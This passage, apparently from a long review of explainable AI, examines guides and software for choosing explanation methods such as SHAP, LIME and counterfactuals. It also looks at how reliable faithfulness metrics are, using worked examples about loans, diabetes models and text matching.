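5. *What can she change?* If the designer chooses a counterfactual instead, the search needs limits. Telling her that she would have got the loan with ten years in work is correct but no help this month.

The guide narrows dozens of techniques to a few and makes the designer think about the question, which people who choose SHAP out of habit may never do. It helps least with the third and fourth judgments, which can reverse the order of her reasons.

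Liao and colleagues recommend asking users why they ask each question, since users often ask the same question for different reasons. They did this in 2020 with a team building a model to predict hospital patients' risk of events such as unplanned admissions. Nine doctors and research nurses produced 54 questions. All nine asked "Why" questions, and six asked how they could lower a patient's risk.

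For the "Why" questions, the guide listed LIME and SHAP, among others. The team chose a different feature-importance method because it could reuse code from an earlier project. That may have been sensible, but it means the team used the guide only to choose the kind of explanation.

The team chose CEM to suggest ways to lower a patient's risk. The algorithm ignored whether a feature could be changed, so the first design listed items from a patient's medical history, such as past emergency visits, as risk factors to eliminate. One participant had already warned that suggestions must be practical: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers then stopped the algorithm from suggesting unchangeable features, and the team worked with medical experts to link other features to resources, for example pneumonia risk to information about a vaccine. The team had found the problem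 by comparing the design with what the doctors said they needed, and the table of techniques would not have revealed it. Unlike most teams, this one also had several explainability researchers.

Other researchers have since tested and extended the question bank, and some have built it into software that matches a user's question to a method. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) applied the bank to 12 sessions in which art historians thought aloud while exploring an AI system. Some of the bank's questions were hard to tell apart and needed interpretation, and several recurring needs weren't in the bank. The researchers added 11 questions and wrote fuller descriptions of the old ones. These descriptions should help two designers classify a question the same way, but they can't show what an applicant meant by it.

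*Information That Matters* (Schmude et al., 2024) extended the question bank for people who know little about AI but are affected by its decisions, using employment prediction and health monitoring as cases. The loan applicant has more in common with this group than with IBM's business users. The extended catalogue includes questions about the context in which a system operates, and post-hoc methods can't answer all of these. If she wants to know whether a person reviewed her application, for instance, the lender has to tell her.

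### Starting from the user's role

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, organize the choice around who needs an explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. They divide people into four groups: *developers* who build the model, *operators* such as doctors and bankers who use its outputs, *validators* such as auditors, and *subjects* such as patients and customers. The "what" step compares methods by four properties:

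- whether they explain one prediction or the whole model
- whether they describe the model's behaviour or its internal workings
- how much access to the model they need
- how much time and computing power they use

The "how" step is a choice between numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools.

Their table of methods lists counterfactuals as suitable for operators, validators and subjects, and LIME and SHAP as suitable for developers and validators. The refused applicant is a subject, so she would get a counterfactual, probably in words. This could help her reapply, but in the United States the bank would still have to give her the principal reasons for its decision. Liao, Gruen and Miller's interviews also suggest that a person's role isn't enough to predict their question. The designers also mentioned the person's reason for wanting an explanation, their stage in using the system, the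 type of data and the urgency of the decision.

Dhar and colleagues describe the matches in their table as starting points, and their own example departs from it. They imagine a hospital that wants to explain a heart patient's predicted risk of readmission to a clinician, using only methods that need little computing power. They choose SHAP, which the table recommends for developers and validators, although the clinician is an operator. Elsewhere they warn that one version, KernelSHAP, often needs hundreds of runs of the model, although faster versions exist for some models. They accept that a doctor may not understand how SHAP works and expect the "how" step to solve this with a bar chart and a sentence of text.

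The result shows how much can go wrong at that step. The chart's top factors are a recent emergency admission (+0.24), low sodium (+0.18) and high blood pressure (+0.15). The accompanying sentence attributes the risk mainly to the emergency visit, low sodium and "multiple prior readmissions", omitting blood pressure and adding a factor outside the chart's top three. It also uses "due to" to link the predicted risk to these factors, which a busy clinician could take as a claim about the patient's illness. A guide that leads to a suitable method can't prevent this kind of mistake.

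### Guidance for a single field

Guides for one field can be more specific about data, settings and checks. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) recommend how to choose a method for models that read very large scans of tissue slides. They base the choice on the question, the model's design, and whether the explanation is for research, a regulator or a clinic.

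| Question | Recommended methods |
|---|---|
| Where did the model focus? | Grad-CAM or attention maps; LIME or RISE if the model's internals aren't available |
| How much did each feature contribute? | Layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT; SHAP for inputs such as cell counts |
| Does this region really influence the output? | Occlusion or RISE |
| Why did the model decide this, in clinical terms? | Tests for concepts such as dead tissue, typical cases, counterfactuals, SHAP |
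| What would flip the prediction? | Counterfactuals, typical cases, trust scores |

Grad-CAM and attention maps highlight parts of an image. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records the effect on the output. Trust scores measure how close a case is to known examples.

The difference between the first and third questions matters because a heat map can highlight a region that merely tends to appear alongside the one the model relies on. To find out whether a region affects the output, a researcher has to alter it and run the model again. Innani and colleagues recommend blurring the region or filling it with neighbouring tissue, because a black square doesn't resemble anything on a real slide. The general guides mostly leave hyperparameters like this one to the reader.

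They also recommend reporting at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method together and describing any disagreement. They say agreement strengthens the evidence, while disagreement points to either a flaw in a method or ambiguous reasoning by the model. But the methods may also have measured different things, as the gradient and occlusion did for the rectangle. A pathologist who took such a disagreement as a warning could review a slide unnecessarily.

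### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organization that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply from different dates, and the EU changed some of those dates in 2026. A delay to the duties for high-risk systems doesn't automatically delay Article 86, so a European lender needs to check that article's date separately.

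The article doesn't name a method. Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, report that scholars dispute whether the Act requires explainability methods at all. Their own framework uses the Act's high-risk areas to decide which properties an explanation needs. They reduce an earlier list of 17 properties to six:

- *Faithfulness:* it reflects the model's behaviour.
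- *Robustness:* small changes to the input don't overturn it.
- *Intuitiveness:* a lay person can understand it.
- *Verifiability:* an expert can compare it with what they already know.
- *Actionability:* it suggests how to change the model or its output.
- *Scalability:* a computer can produce it in a practical time, even for a large model.

The user follows a flowchart from both ends, one for the type of decision and the other for the person receiving the explanation. A loan is a case of access to resources, which calls for verifiability and actionability. The applicant is the subject of the decision and wants to know how to change it, which calls for intuitiveness and actionability. Every use also needs faithfulness, so the bank should look for a method that is faithful, verifiable, actionable and intuitive.

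The bank next looks for the method that has the most of these properties and can run on its model. Krutský and colleagues don't provide a table of how each method performs, so the bank has to judge this itself. Counterfactuals look like a good candidate because they suggest a change and are easy to check against the model. But counting properties would treat an unfaithful method the same as an unintuitive one, even though Krutský and colleagues call an unfaithful explanation useless at best.

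Krutský and colleagues define verifiability partly as agreement with prior expert knowledge, so it can also conflict with faithfulness. If the bank checks explanations against expert knowledge, as some practitioners do, it could reject a faithful explanation that exposes a fault in its model.

### Calculating a ranking

A procedure published in 2025 replaces some of this judgment with arithmetic. It filters out methods that don't meet the user's requirements, ranks the rest using ten multi-criteria decision techniques, and combines the ten rankings with a Borda count.

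Multi-criteria decision techniques are formulas for comparing options that are better in some ways and worse in others. The simplest multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. As an illustration with invented scores out of 10, suppose SHAP gets 9 for faithfulness and 4 for speed, while LIME gets 6 and 8. If faithfulness has a weight of 0.7 and speed 0.3, SHAP wins:

SHAP: 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5
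LIME: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6

With equal weights, LIME scores higher, 7.0 to 6.5. Someone has to decide how much speed matters compared with faithfulness, because the formula doesn't determine the weights.

Using ten techniques makes the result less dependent on any one formula. A Borda count then combines the rankings by giving points for each position. With three methods, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. Here is another invented illustration, in which SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual method have passed the filter:

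| | Ranking by six techniques | Ranking by four techniques | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1st | 3rd | 6 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 12 |
| LIME | 2nd | 1st | 6 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 14 |
| Counterfactual method | 3rd | 2nd | 6 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4 |

LIME wins, although six of the ten techniques put SHAP first. Now suppose a stricter requirement removes the counterfactual method at the start, and every technique still ranks SHAP and LIME in the same order. First place is now worth 1 point, so SHAP wins by 6 to 4. The winner therefore depends on whether the comparison includes a third method that had no chance of winning.

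If all ten techniques use the same scores and weights, their agreement is also little evidence that those numbers are right. A mistaken faithfulness score for SHAP would affect every ranking.

A ranking also cannot show that the methods on the list answer the same question. In this illustration, the applicant who wants to know how to get the loan would receive LIME's coefficients, because the counterfactual method came last. The bank could avoid this by requiring methods to answer a *How to be that* question, so that only suitable ones are ranked, but it would then have to know the applicant's question before the calculation starts.

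### Evidence on whether guides improve choices

Most of the evidence for these guides concerns whether they seem reasonable. Liao, Pribić and colleagues tried their process in two projects, the hospital model and a crime-analysis tool, though the crime-analysis team had completed only the first half of the process. They also report positive feedback from designers and engineers who helped develop the process. Dhar and colleagues' hospital case is a thought experiment, and they leave empirical validation to future work. Krutský and colleagues conclude that non-experts can use their framework, but their support is a worked example about software that watches for cheating in exams, not a trial with non-experts. Innani and colleagues draw on more than 100 pathology studies, but these are evidence about explanation methods, not about how well people choose with the guide.

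None of this compares people who used a guide with people who chose without one. A direct test could give data scientists the same model and the same applicant's question, but give only half of them the guide. Researchers could then check whether the chosen method answered the question, and whether applicants who read the resulting explanations could predict what the model would do if their circumstances changed. The second check matters because a guide could lead more people to a suitable method without helping anyone understand its output.

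## Selecting a method automatically by scoring explanations

A bank that follows a written guide still has to choose between LIME and SHAP and set them up by hand. Several research groups have built software to automate this work. It produces explanations with each candidate method, scores them with evaluation metrics, and recommends the method and settings with the best score. The approach comes from automated machine learning (AutoML), in which a program trains many prediction models and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors. To rank explanations similarly, someone first has to choose the metrics and weight them.

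Most of these systems go through roughly the same steps:

1. Remove the methods that can't run on the model or that give the wrong kind of explanation.
2. Explain a sample of predictions with each remaining method.
3. Score the explanations with one or more metrics.
4. Change the method's settings, then explain and score again.
5. Rank the methods by the best score each one reached.

### AutoXAI and its inputs

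Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, introduced AutoXAI, a framework that carries out all five steps. They believed they were the first to formalize and build the complete process. Others had already worked on parts of it. For instance, Recio-García, Parejas-Llanovarced and colleagues (2021), in *A Case-Based Approach for the Selection of Explanation Algorithms in Image Classification*, proposed selecting a method by referring to earlier cases.

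Cugny and colleagues illustrate AutoXAI with two invented characters. Bob is a physician who uses a neural network to predict how a patient's diabetes will progress, and Alice is the data scientist who has to explain its predictions to him. Alice gives AutoXAI the trained model and the data. She then picks the question "Why this prediction?" from a list based on the XAI Question Bank, and chooses a summary of the features as the type of explanation. Finally, she gives a weight to each property the explanation should have. The default weight is 1, and AutoXAI ignores any property with a weight of 0.

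Alice and Bob want faithful explanations because the decisions are serious, stable ones because blood measurements are noisy, and short ones because Bob is busy. They set the weights at 2 for faithfulness, 1 for stability and 0.5 for brevity.

AutoXAI labels each method and metric with the questions and types of explanation it suits, then uses these labels to filter them. The only methods that match Alice's answers are LIME and KernelSHAP. Cugny and colleagues also want to spare data scientists from checking whether a method can run on their model, but the labels they describe don't record this. The omission didn't affect Alice because LIME and KernelSHAP can run on almost any model.

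### The three metrics

AutoXAI measures stability by looking for a similar input with a very different explanation. If e(x) is the explanation for input x, then

robustness loss = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any x′ near x

where the double bars stand for the length of the difference. A lower loss is better. For the 2-by-3 rectangle, the gradient is (3, 2), and widening the rectangle by 0.1 changes it to (3, 2.1). The explanation has moved as far as the input, so the ratio is 1, and it is also 1 for any other small change. The Shapley values for a baseline of zero go from (3, 3) to (3.15, 3.15), a ratio of about 2.1, so their loss is at least that high. An explanation that was the same for every input would have a perfect loss of 0, which is why a selector can't rely on stability alone.

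For faithfulness, AutoXAI uses a metric called infidelity. It makes a small random change I to the input and tests whether the attributions predict the effect on the output:

infidelity = the average of [ I · e(x) − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

The term I · e(x) multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's attribution and adds up the results. The inner bracket is the actual change in the model's output.

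Suppose the perturbation I changes each side of the rectangle by 0.1 in either direction, with all four combinations equally likely. The gradient predicts the change in area almost perfectly, so its infidelity is only 0.0001. The Shapley values for a baseline of (1, 1) are (2, 3), and their infidelity is 0.0201, about 200 times as high. Yet (2, 3) is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to know why this rectangle is larger than a unit square. Infidelity multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature, which makes sense if the attribution is a slope. A contribution measured from a baseline can be correct and still score badly, so choosing a method by infidelity partly determines which question the explanation will answer.

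The metric for brevity is simply the number of features in the explanation.

### Combining the scores and searching the settings

AutoXAI converts the results so that higher is always better and puts them on a common scale. It then combines them into a total:

total = (1/c) · Σ (weight × scaled score)

where c is the number of properties. The scaling uses the results that AutoXAI has already seen in the same run, beginning with each method's default settings. The same weight can therefore have a different effect on different data. In the two medical examples that Cugny and colleagues report, dropping one feature raises the scaled brevity score by about 0.30 on the first dataset and 0.41 on the second.

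AutoXAI then searches for the settings with the highest total. For LIME, it varies the number of features shown and the number of altered copies. For KernelSHAP, it also varies the rule for deciding which features to leave out. Trying every combination would take too long, so it uses Bayesian optimization. This fits a probabilistic model to the results so far, tests untried settings that the model estimates would score well, and updates the model after each test. Alice limits the search to 25 rounds.

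Cugny and colleagues don't list SHAP's baseline among their settings, although it can determine whether a refused applicant's income ranks first or last in the explanation. Adding it to the search might not help, because the search would select the best-scoring baseline, while the applicant might want a comparison with people who only just got a loan.

### Recomputing the diabetes ranking

The first test used records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. Cugny and colleagues published six rows of the ranking, for explanations with one, three and five features. The last column of the table below is a recalculation with the weight for brevity set to zero.

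| Method and number of features | Stability | Faithfulness | Brevity | Total (weights 1, 2, 0.5) | Total without brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 1 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 | 1.20 |
| LIME, 3 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 | 1.34 |
| LIME, 5 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 | 1.41 |
| SHAP, 1 | 0.310 | −0.924 | 1.351 | −0.287 | −0.77 |
| SHAP, 3 | −0.319 | −0.975 | 0.745 | −0.633 | −1.13 |
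| SHAP, 5 | 0.014 | −1.000 | 0.139 | −0.639 | −0.99 |

The total in the first row, for example, is

(1 × 0.727 + 2 × 0.833 + 0.5 × 1.351) / 3 = 1.023

With Alice and Bob's weights, the LIME explanation with one feature comes first, but only by 0.004. If they had given brevity a weight just below 0.48 instead of 0.5, the explanation with three features would have won. Below about 0.22, the one with five features wins. It is hard to imagine a physician with a firm view on whether brevity deserves 0.5 or 0.47. (The recalculation reuses the published rows. In a new run, different weights would also lead the search to different settings.)

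The choice between LIME and SHAP is much less sensitive to the weights. At each length, LIME scores higher than SHAP on stability and faithfulness and the same on brevity, so changing the weights can change how much of LIME's explanation Bob sees but cannot put SHAP first among these six.

That still matters to the person who gets the explanation. If the bank sent the refused applicant a one-feature version of her attributions, it would mention her credit score but leave out her income and debt. Cugny and colleagues warn that a short explanation can hide a bias in the model, and they want Bob to look at explanations of several lengths before choosing one. AutoXAI therefore lets the user make the final choice from the ranking.

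In the second test, the model used eight features to predict whether patients in the Pima Indians dataset had diabetes. For one-feature explanations, LIME again scored higher than SHAP, but only narrowly, at 1.412 to 1.282. LIME's one-feature explanation was the best of the published rows on all three metrics, so it would have ranked first among them under any weights. For five-feature explanations, SHAP scored higher, at 0.070 to −0.185.

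Cugny and colleagues suggest that SHAP did much worse on the first dataset because the network made little use of interactions between features, or used them in a way that KernelSHAP's linear approximation missed. The infidelity formula may also have put SHAP at a disadvantage, because SHAP's contributions aren't slopes. But the formula can't be the whole explanation, since SHAP and LIME had similar faithfulness scores on the Pima data.

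The two results do support one argument for this kind of software, which is that a published ranking of explanation methods may not hold for another dataset or model. It therefore makes sense to compare the methods on one's own data and model.

### Choosing examples instead of features

AutoXAI can also choose methods that explain a model through examples. In the second case by Cugny and colleagues, an invented security manager called Charli has trained a spam filter and wants to know what kinds of message it gets wrong. The candidates are ProtoDash, a similar method called MMD-critic, and k-medoids, an ordinary clustering algorithm that picks a central member of each group. This case needs different metrics:

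- *Non-representativeness* is the average distance from each message to the nearest example on the list. Lower is better.
- *Diversity* is the average distance between pairs of examples. A higher value means less repetition.
- *Size* is the number of examples.

Cugny and colleagues devised the non-representativeness metric. Without a penalty for size, a longer list would always score better on it, and the perfect list would contain every message.

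Charli weights representativeness at 2, diversity at 1 and size at 2. K-medoids scores highest, with a total of 0.483 for 16 examples, just ahead of MMD-critic, with 0.466 for 13. If Charli wants no more than five examples, MMD-critic scores highest with 0.367, and k-medoids drops to 0.331. In the diabetes test, a preference for brevity changed only the length of the explanation, but here it also changes which method is selected.

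The winning list included a legitimate message about hotel prices that the filter had blocked, and a spam message about winning money that it had let through. Charli can show these to colleagues, but has to work out why the filter misclassifies such messages.

### Making the search affordable

Scoring an explanation can take far longer than producing it. To measure robustness, the program searches around each input for the neighbour whose explanation differs most, and it must produce a new explanation for every neighbour it tries. Cugny and colleagues needed 488 seconds on a laptop to score LIME's robustness once on the diabetes data. At that speed, 25 rounds would take about 3.4 hours for LIME alone.

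They adapted three shortcuts from AutoML. *Sampling* explains only some of the cases. *Early stopping* ends the scoring once further cases barely change the result, or ends the search when the best total stops improving. *Information sharing* reuses earlier work, such as the neighbours that caused the largest changes under previous settings. They timed the last two:

| Seconds to score LIME | No shortcuts | Early stopping | Information sharing | Both |
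|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 488.04 | 17.45 | 34.15 | 1.22 |
| Infidelity | 11.84 | 0.46 | 9.32 | 0.35 |

With both shortcuts, 25 rounds of robustness scoring would take about half a minute. The average scores changed little, but the standard deviation rose from 0.64 to 3.12 for robustness and from 0.06 to 0.60 for infidelity. These figures were calculated before scaling, so they don't translate directly into the totals in the ranking. Still, with this much noise, a lead of 0.004 is a poor reason to prefer one explanation to another.

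### PnPXAI and o-MEGA

Later systems cover more kinds of model. PnPXAI, a framework from 2025, detects the architecture of the user's neural network, recommends explanation methods that suit it, and tunes their settings. Many methods depend on a network's internal parts. Grad-CAM, for example, needs a kind of layer found in networks for images, and layer-wise relevance propagation needs a rule for each type of layer. Without PnPXAI, a data scientist would have to look up these requirements for every method. A program can check them by inspecting the network, without knowing anything about the user.

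*o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) presents a selector of explanation methods for models that judge whether two texts mean the same thing. In its test case, the model searches claims that fact-checkers have already examined for one similar in meaning to a social media post. An explanation scores each word, or piece of a word, by how much it contributed to the match.

The user supplies a model, a list of candidate methods, a range for each method's settings, and weights for faithfulness and plausibility. The software has 11 methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and several that use gradients. Kriš and colleagues describe the 2022 AutoXAI as offering only SHAP and LIME, but it also has three methods for choosing examples.

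They measure faithfulness by deleting words. The standard versions of their two metrics are

comprehensiveness = f(whole text) − f(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = f(whole text) − f(highlighted words alone)

where f is the model's output, in this case the similarity between post and claim. If the highlighted words are the ones the model relied on, removing them should reduce the similarity a great deal, and keeping only those words should reduce it very little. The calculation averages over several cutoffs for how many words count as highlighted.

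Plausibility measures how well the explanation matches one that a person would give. Five annotators marked the words they thought showed why a post matched a claim. Kriš and colleagues discarded the post-claim pairs with no majority and kept 512. One of their metrics is the number of words marked by both the annotators and the explanation, divided by the number marked by either. If the annotators marked four words and the explanation marked five, with three in common, the score is 3/6, or 0.5.

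The table shows the results for six of the 11 methods, with equal weights for faithfulness and plausibility.

| Method | Average | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.963 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.797 | 0.627 | 0.967 |
| Saliency (a gradient method) | 0.794 | 0.621 | 0.966 |
| LIME | 0.781 | 0.599 | 0.962 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.757 | 0.563 | 0.952 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.641 | 0.354 | 0.927 |

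Kriš and colleagues recommend occlusion, based on a score that weights faithfulness and plausibility equally. The equal weights are misleading because the 11 methods differ by only 0.04 in faithfulness but by 0.32 in plausibility. Ranking them by plausibility alone gives the same order, except that one method moves up two places. Gradient SHAP would overtake occlusion only if faithfulness had more than 92% of the weight.

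The system therefore mostly automates a habit of the data scientists studied by Krishna and colleagues, who often chose the chart that fitted their expectations. For instance, a faithful explanation that highlighted a shared hashtag would lose points for plausibility if the annotators had marked only the words that carry the meaning. With its best settings, occlusion hid five pieces of text at a time, which tends to give neighbouring words similar scores. This may have helped its explanations resemble the phrases that people marked.

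### When o-MEGA's runs disagree

o-MEGA searches for good settings with Optuna, a software library that offers several search strategies. Kriš and colleagues prefer the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, which separates the settings it has tried into better and worse groups and looks for new ones that resemble the better group. They compared it with an exhaustive search, and both found the same method, with a score of 0.784. The Parzen search took 23 minutes and 14 trials, while the exhaustive search took 67 minutes and 35 trials.

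They chose saliency over occlusion. In a second comparison, the software treated faithfulness and plausibility as separate goals instead of adding them together. The Parzen and exhaustive searches then chose occlusion, while two other strategies chose saliency. Kriš and colleagues call saliency optimal in the first comparison and inferior in the second.

Noise in the search can't easily explain this, because an exhaustive search tries every candidate. In the second comparison, it found an occlusion explanation with an average score of 0.80. That explanation should have beaten saliency's 0.784 in the first comparison if both runs had used the same candidates and data. Kriš and colleagues don't explain the difference. A practitioner who ran the software once would see one recommendation and have no reason to suspect that another run might give a different one.

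Treating the goals separately lets someone discard a method without setting any weights if another method is better on both scores. In the main results, Gradient SHAP beats saliency on both faithfulness and plausibility, and only occlusion and Gradient SHAP remain after all such comparisons. A person could then choose between two methods instead of 11 and see the trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility.

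The time savings are also modest evidence for the search strategy. Kriš and colleagues justify the strategy with an example of five settings with ten values each, which make 100,000 combinations. But their own comparison had at most 35 trials, and testing all of them took little more than an hour.

### Borrowing results from similar datasets

The systems described so far explain predictions on the user's own data and score those explanations. A later recommender, presented in *AutoXAI: a meta-learning approach for recommendation of explanation techniques*, avoids most of this work by reusing scores from other datasets. It is also called AutoXAI, which causes some confusion because the name has other uses. KInIT, the Slovak institute behind o-MEGA, uses it on its *Explainable AI* page for an earlier project of its own, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*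 (2026) uses it for the whole field.

Meta-learning means learning from the results of earlier machine-learning tasks. Usually, researchers record the characteristics of many datasets and how well each algorithm did on them, then train a model to predict which algorithm will suit a new dataset. The recommender instead looks for the most similar dataset in its records. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consulting company's summary of the paper, describes the process for tabular data and global explanations. Once the software finds a close match, it retrieves the scores that each explanation method got on that dataset and recommends the method that best meets the user's chosen metrics.

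It measures similarity by optimal transport, the least total movement needed to turn one dataset into the other:

distance = the minimum of Σ γᵢⱼ · d(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here γᵢⱼ is the share of the data that moves from point aᵢ in the first dataset to point bⱼ in the second, and d is the distance between the two points. Suppose one bank has three customers with incomes of $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000. A second bank's customers earn $25,000, $35,000 and $45,000, so each income has to move by $5,000, and the distance between the datasets is 5,000. A third bank's customers earn $20,000, $30,000 and $100,000. Only one income has to move, but by $60,000, so the distance, averaged over the three customers, is 20,000. The first bank should borrow its results from the second bank because their datasets are closer.

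Researchers have used the same idea for other tasks where there are no right answers to check against. *LOTUS* uses it to recommend algorithms for finding outliers. *Applications of Optimal Transport Distances in Unsupervised AutoML* also covers clustering, and states the underlying assumption that whatever worked well on data with a similar distribution will work well on the new data.

This assumption is more doubtful for explanations because they depend on the model as well as the data. If the first bank replaced a linear model with a neural network trained on the same records, its nearest match would stay the same, but a method that suited the linear model might not suit the network. The recommender would need separate scores for each kind of model to account for the difference.

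According to OwnYourAI, the recommender picked the best-scoring method on 19 of 21 datasets, while fixed choices such as always using LIME did so on only five to seven. OwnYourAI is reporting these figures second-hand and has a service to sell. If they are right, they are a reason not to use one familiar method for everything, at least for someone who accepts the eight metrics used for scoring, which include correctness, compactness and speed. The test shows that the recommender can predict which method will score best, but that method may score only slightly higher than LIME on some of the datasets.

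According to the summary, the recommendations also stayed the same over 90% of the time when the researchers added noise to unimportant features. This suggests that the recommendations are stable, but it isn't evidence that they are good, since software that always recommended LIME would be perfectly stable.

### Which of the five decisions the software makes

| Decision | AutoXAI (2022) | PnPXAI | o-MEGA | Meta-learning recommender |
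|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which methods can run? | Filters by question and type of explanation | Detects the network's architecture | Offers a set for text models | Offers global methods for tables |
| Which question? | User picks from a list | Left to the user | Fixed: which words made the texts match? | Fixed: how does the model behave overall? |
| Which method and settings? | Searches and ranks | Recommends and tunes | Searches and ranks | Recommends from stored scores |
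| Is it faithful? | Metrics | Metrics | Metrics, plus human annotations for plausibility | Stored metric scores |
| How should the user read it? | Left to the user | Left to the user | Left to the user | Left to the user |

All four systems concentrate on the third decision and make it by automating a version of the fourth, so their recommendations are only as good as their metrics. None of them works out the user's question. The 2022 AutoXAI comes closest by offering a list, but its infidelity metric gives better scores to slopes whether or not Alice and Bob want them.

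There is little evidence about users. Cugny and colleagues leave feedback from real users to future work, and the weights in their tests came from invented users. Kriš and colleagues conclude that occlusion's explanations are accessible to people who aren't experts, but their annotators only marked words in posts and claims, and nobody read an explanation and answered questions about it. PnPXAI's developers do report user surveys, which can show whether people find a tool useful but not whether they read its output correctly.

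*AlignXAI*, Amare's project at the University of Tartu, involves users earlier, in defining what counts as a good explanation. It proposes learning a person's priorities from their choices between pairs of explanations, so nobody has to invent a weight for brevity. The software searches for a scoring rule that ranks the preferred explanation higher in each pair, then uses it to rank explanations for new cases. For instance, if Bob preferred LIME's five-feature explanation to the one-feature version, and his other two weights stayed the same, his weight for brevity would have to be below about 0.35.

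This is a more natural way to find out what Bob likes, but the software would also learn any mistakes in his judgment. The data scientists in the 2020 census study found scrambled explanations about as reasonable as real ones.

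## Whether high scores mean faithful and useful explanations

Selection software treats the explanation with the best score as the best one. This makes sense only if explanations with higher scores are more faithful to the model, and if more faithful explanations help people with their work. Researchers have tested both assumptions and found problems with each.

### Why there is no answer key

A bank can check its prediction model against past loans because it knows who repaid, but it has no similar record of correct explanations. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) note that a "correct" explanation could describe either what causes the outcome in the world or what influences the model's prediction. Faithfulness concerns the second. If the bank's model relies on phone prices, a faithful explanation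 has to mention them, whether or not they affect repayment. The bank therefore can't test faithfulness by comparing explanations with a loan officer's list of good reasons for refusal. It also can't tell what influenced a prediction by inspecting its neural network, which is why it needs an explanation method.

Metrics substitute for the missing answers. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review in which Dembinsky and colleagues counted more than 400 metrics in 41 families. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also report that several studies have tested the metrics, and all found that many widely used ones are unreliable and give unstable results when the experimental set-up changes.

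Even a reliable score would only be useful for comparing explanation methods. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, searched 15 surveys for a threshold above which an explanation counts as acceptable, and found none. Software can therefore report that LIME scored higher than SHAP on a dataset even when both are too poor to use.

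### How removing features distorts the score

Most faithfulness metrics remove the features that an explanation ranks highly and measure how much the prediction changes. But the model needs a value for every input, so the metric must replace what it removes. In a photograph, a patch of random noise may be unlike anything the model saw in training. If the prediction then changes sharply, the cause could be the loss of an important region or the unfamiliar patch itself. With white digits on a black background, by contrast, replacing pixels with black may change almost nothing.

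One way round this is to retrain. A procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain") deletes the top-ranked features from the training data, trains a new model on what is left and measures the loss of accuracy. The new model has been trained with the gaps, but it isn't the model that refused the applicant. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that a test of faithfulness counts only if the model was trained on the kind of altered input the test uses. That suits developers who can plan the training around it, but would usually come too late for a bank with a finished model.

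The replacement value can also favour one explanation method over another. Suppose a credit score is 2 points for every year in work plus 1 point for every $1,000 of savings. An applicant has 6 years in work and $10,000 in savings, and the averages are 5 years and $2,000. One method explains her score by measuring each feature from zero, and another measures from the average. A metric then replaces each method's top-ranked feature and records how far the score falls.

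| Explanation | Years in work | Savings | Ranked first | Fall if the metric uses zero | Fall if the metric uses the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured from zero | 12 | 10 | Years in work | 12 | 2 |
| Measured from the average | 2 | 8 | Savings | 10 | 8 |

A larger fall counts as more faithful, so the first explanation scores higher when the metric uses zeros and the second scores higher when it uses averages. Both explanations are correct, and the scores show only which one uses the same baseline as the metric. In an experiment by Han and colleagues with a real network, the best methods similarly changed when random noise replaced zeros.

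Sarpong and Commey give an extreme case, a metric that checks whether the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. Methods built to satisfy that condition, such as SHAP, pass automatically, and the metric penalizes the rest for not meeting a condition they weren't designed to meet. Removal tests can have the reverse effect. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that integrated gradients and a version of SHAP for neural networks score relatively low on these tests, despite their strong theoretical basis. The scores can't show whether these methods are less faithful than their theory suggests or the tests measure something that Shapley values were never meant to show.

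### Faithfulness metrics that contradict one another

Shanklin and colleagues prove that for any two of the metrics infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, there are explanations that the two metrics rank in opposite orders. The 2-by-3 rectangle gives an example. On infidelity, with small changes to the sides, the gradient (3, 2) scores far better than the Shapley values (2, 3) for a baseline of (1, 1). The Shapley values score better on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output falls when the top feature goes back to its baseline. They rank height first, and resetting the height reduces the area by 4. The gradient ranks width first, and resetting the width reduces the area by 3.

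They argue that neither metric is wrong. "Accurately reflects the model" leaves three things open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which responses from the model count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Anyone who uses a metric has made these choices and ought to be able to defend them in their particular case. As an example, Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that an American bank proposed for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice. The procedure ranks possible notices of a fixed length by their average Shapley contribution. The rules for such notices justify some of its choices, but the only justification for others is their mathematical properties.

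This also limits what tests of metrics can show. Tomsett and colleagues, whose work Shanklin and colleagues cite, applied reliability tests from psychology to metrics for image heat maps and found that the metrics don't all measure the same thing. A metric could pass all of these tests and still measure the wrong thing for a refused applicant.

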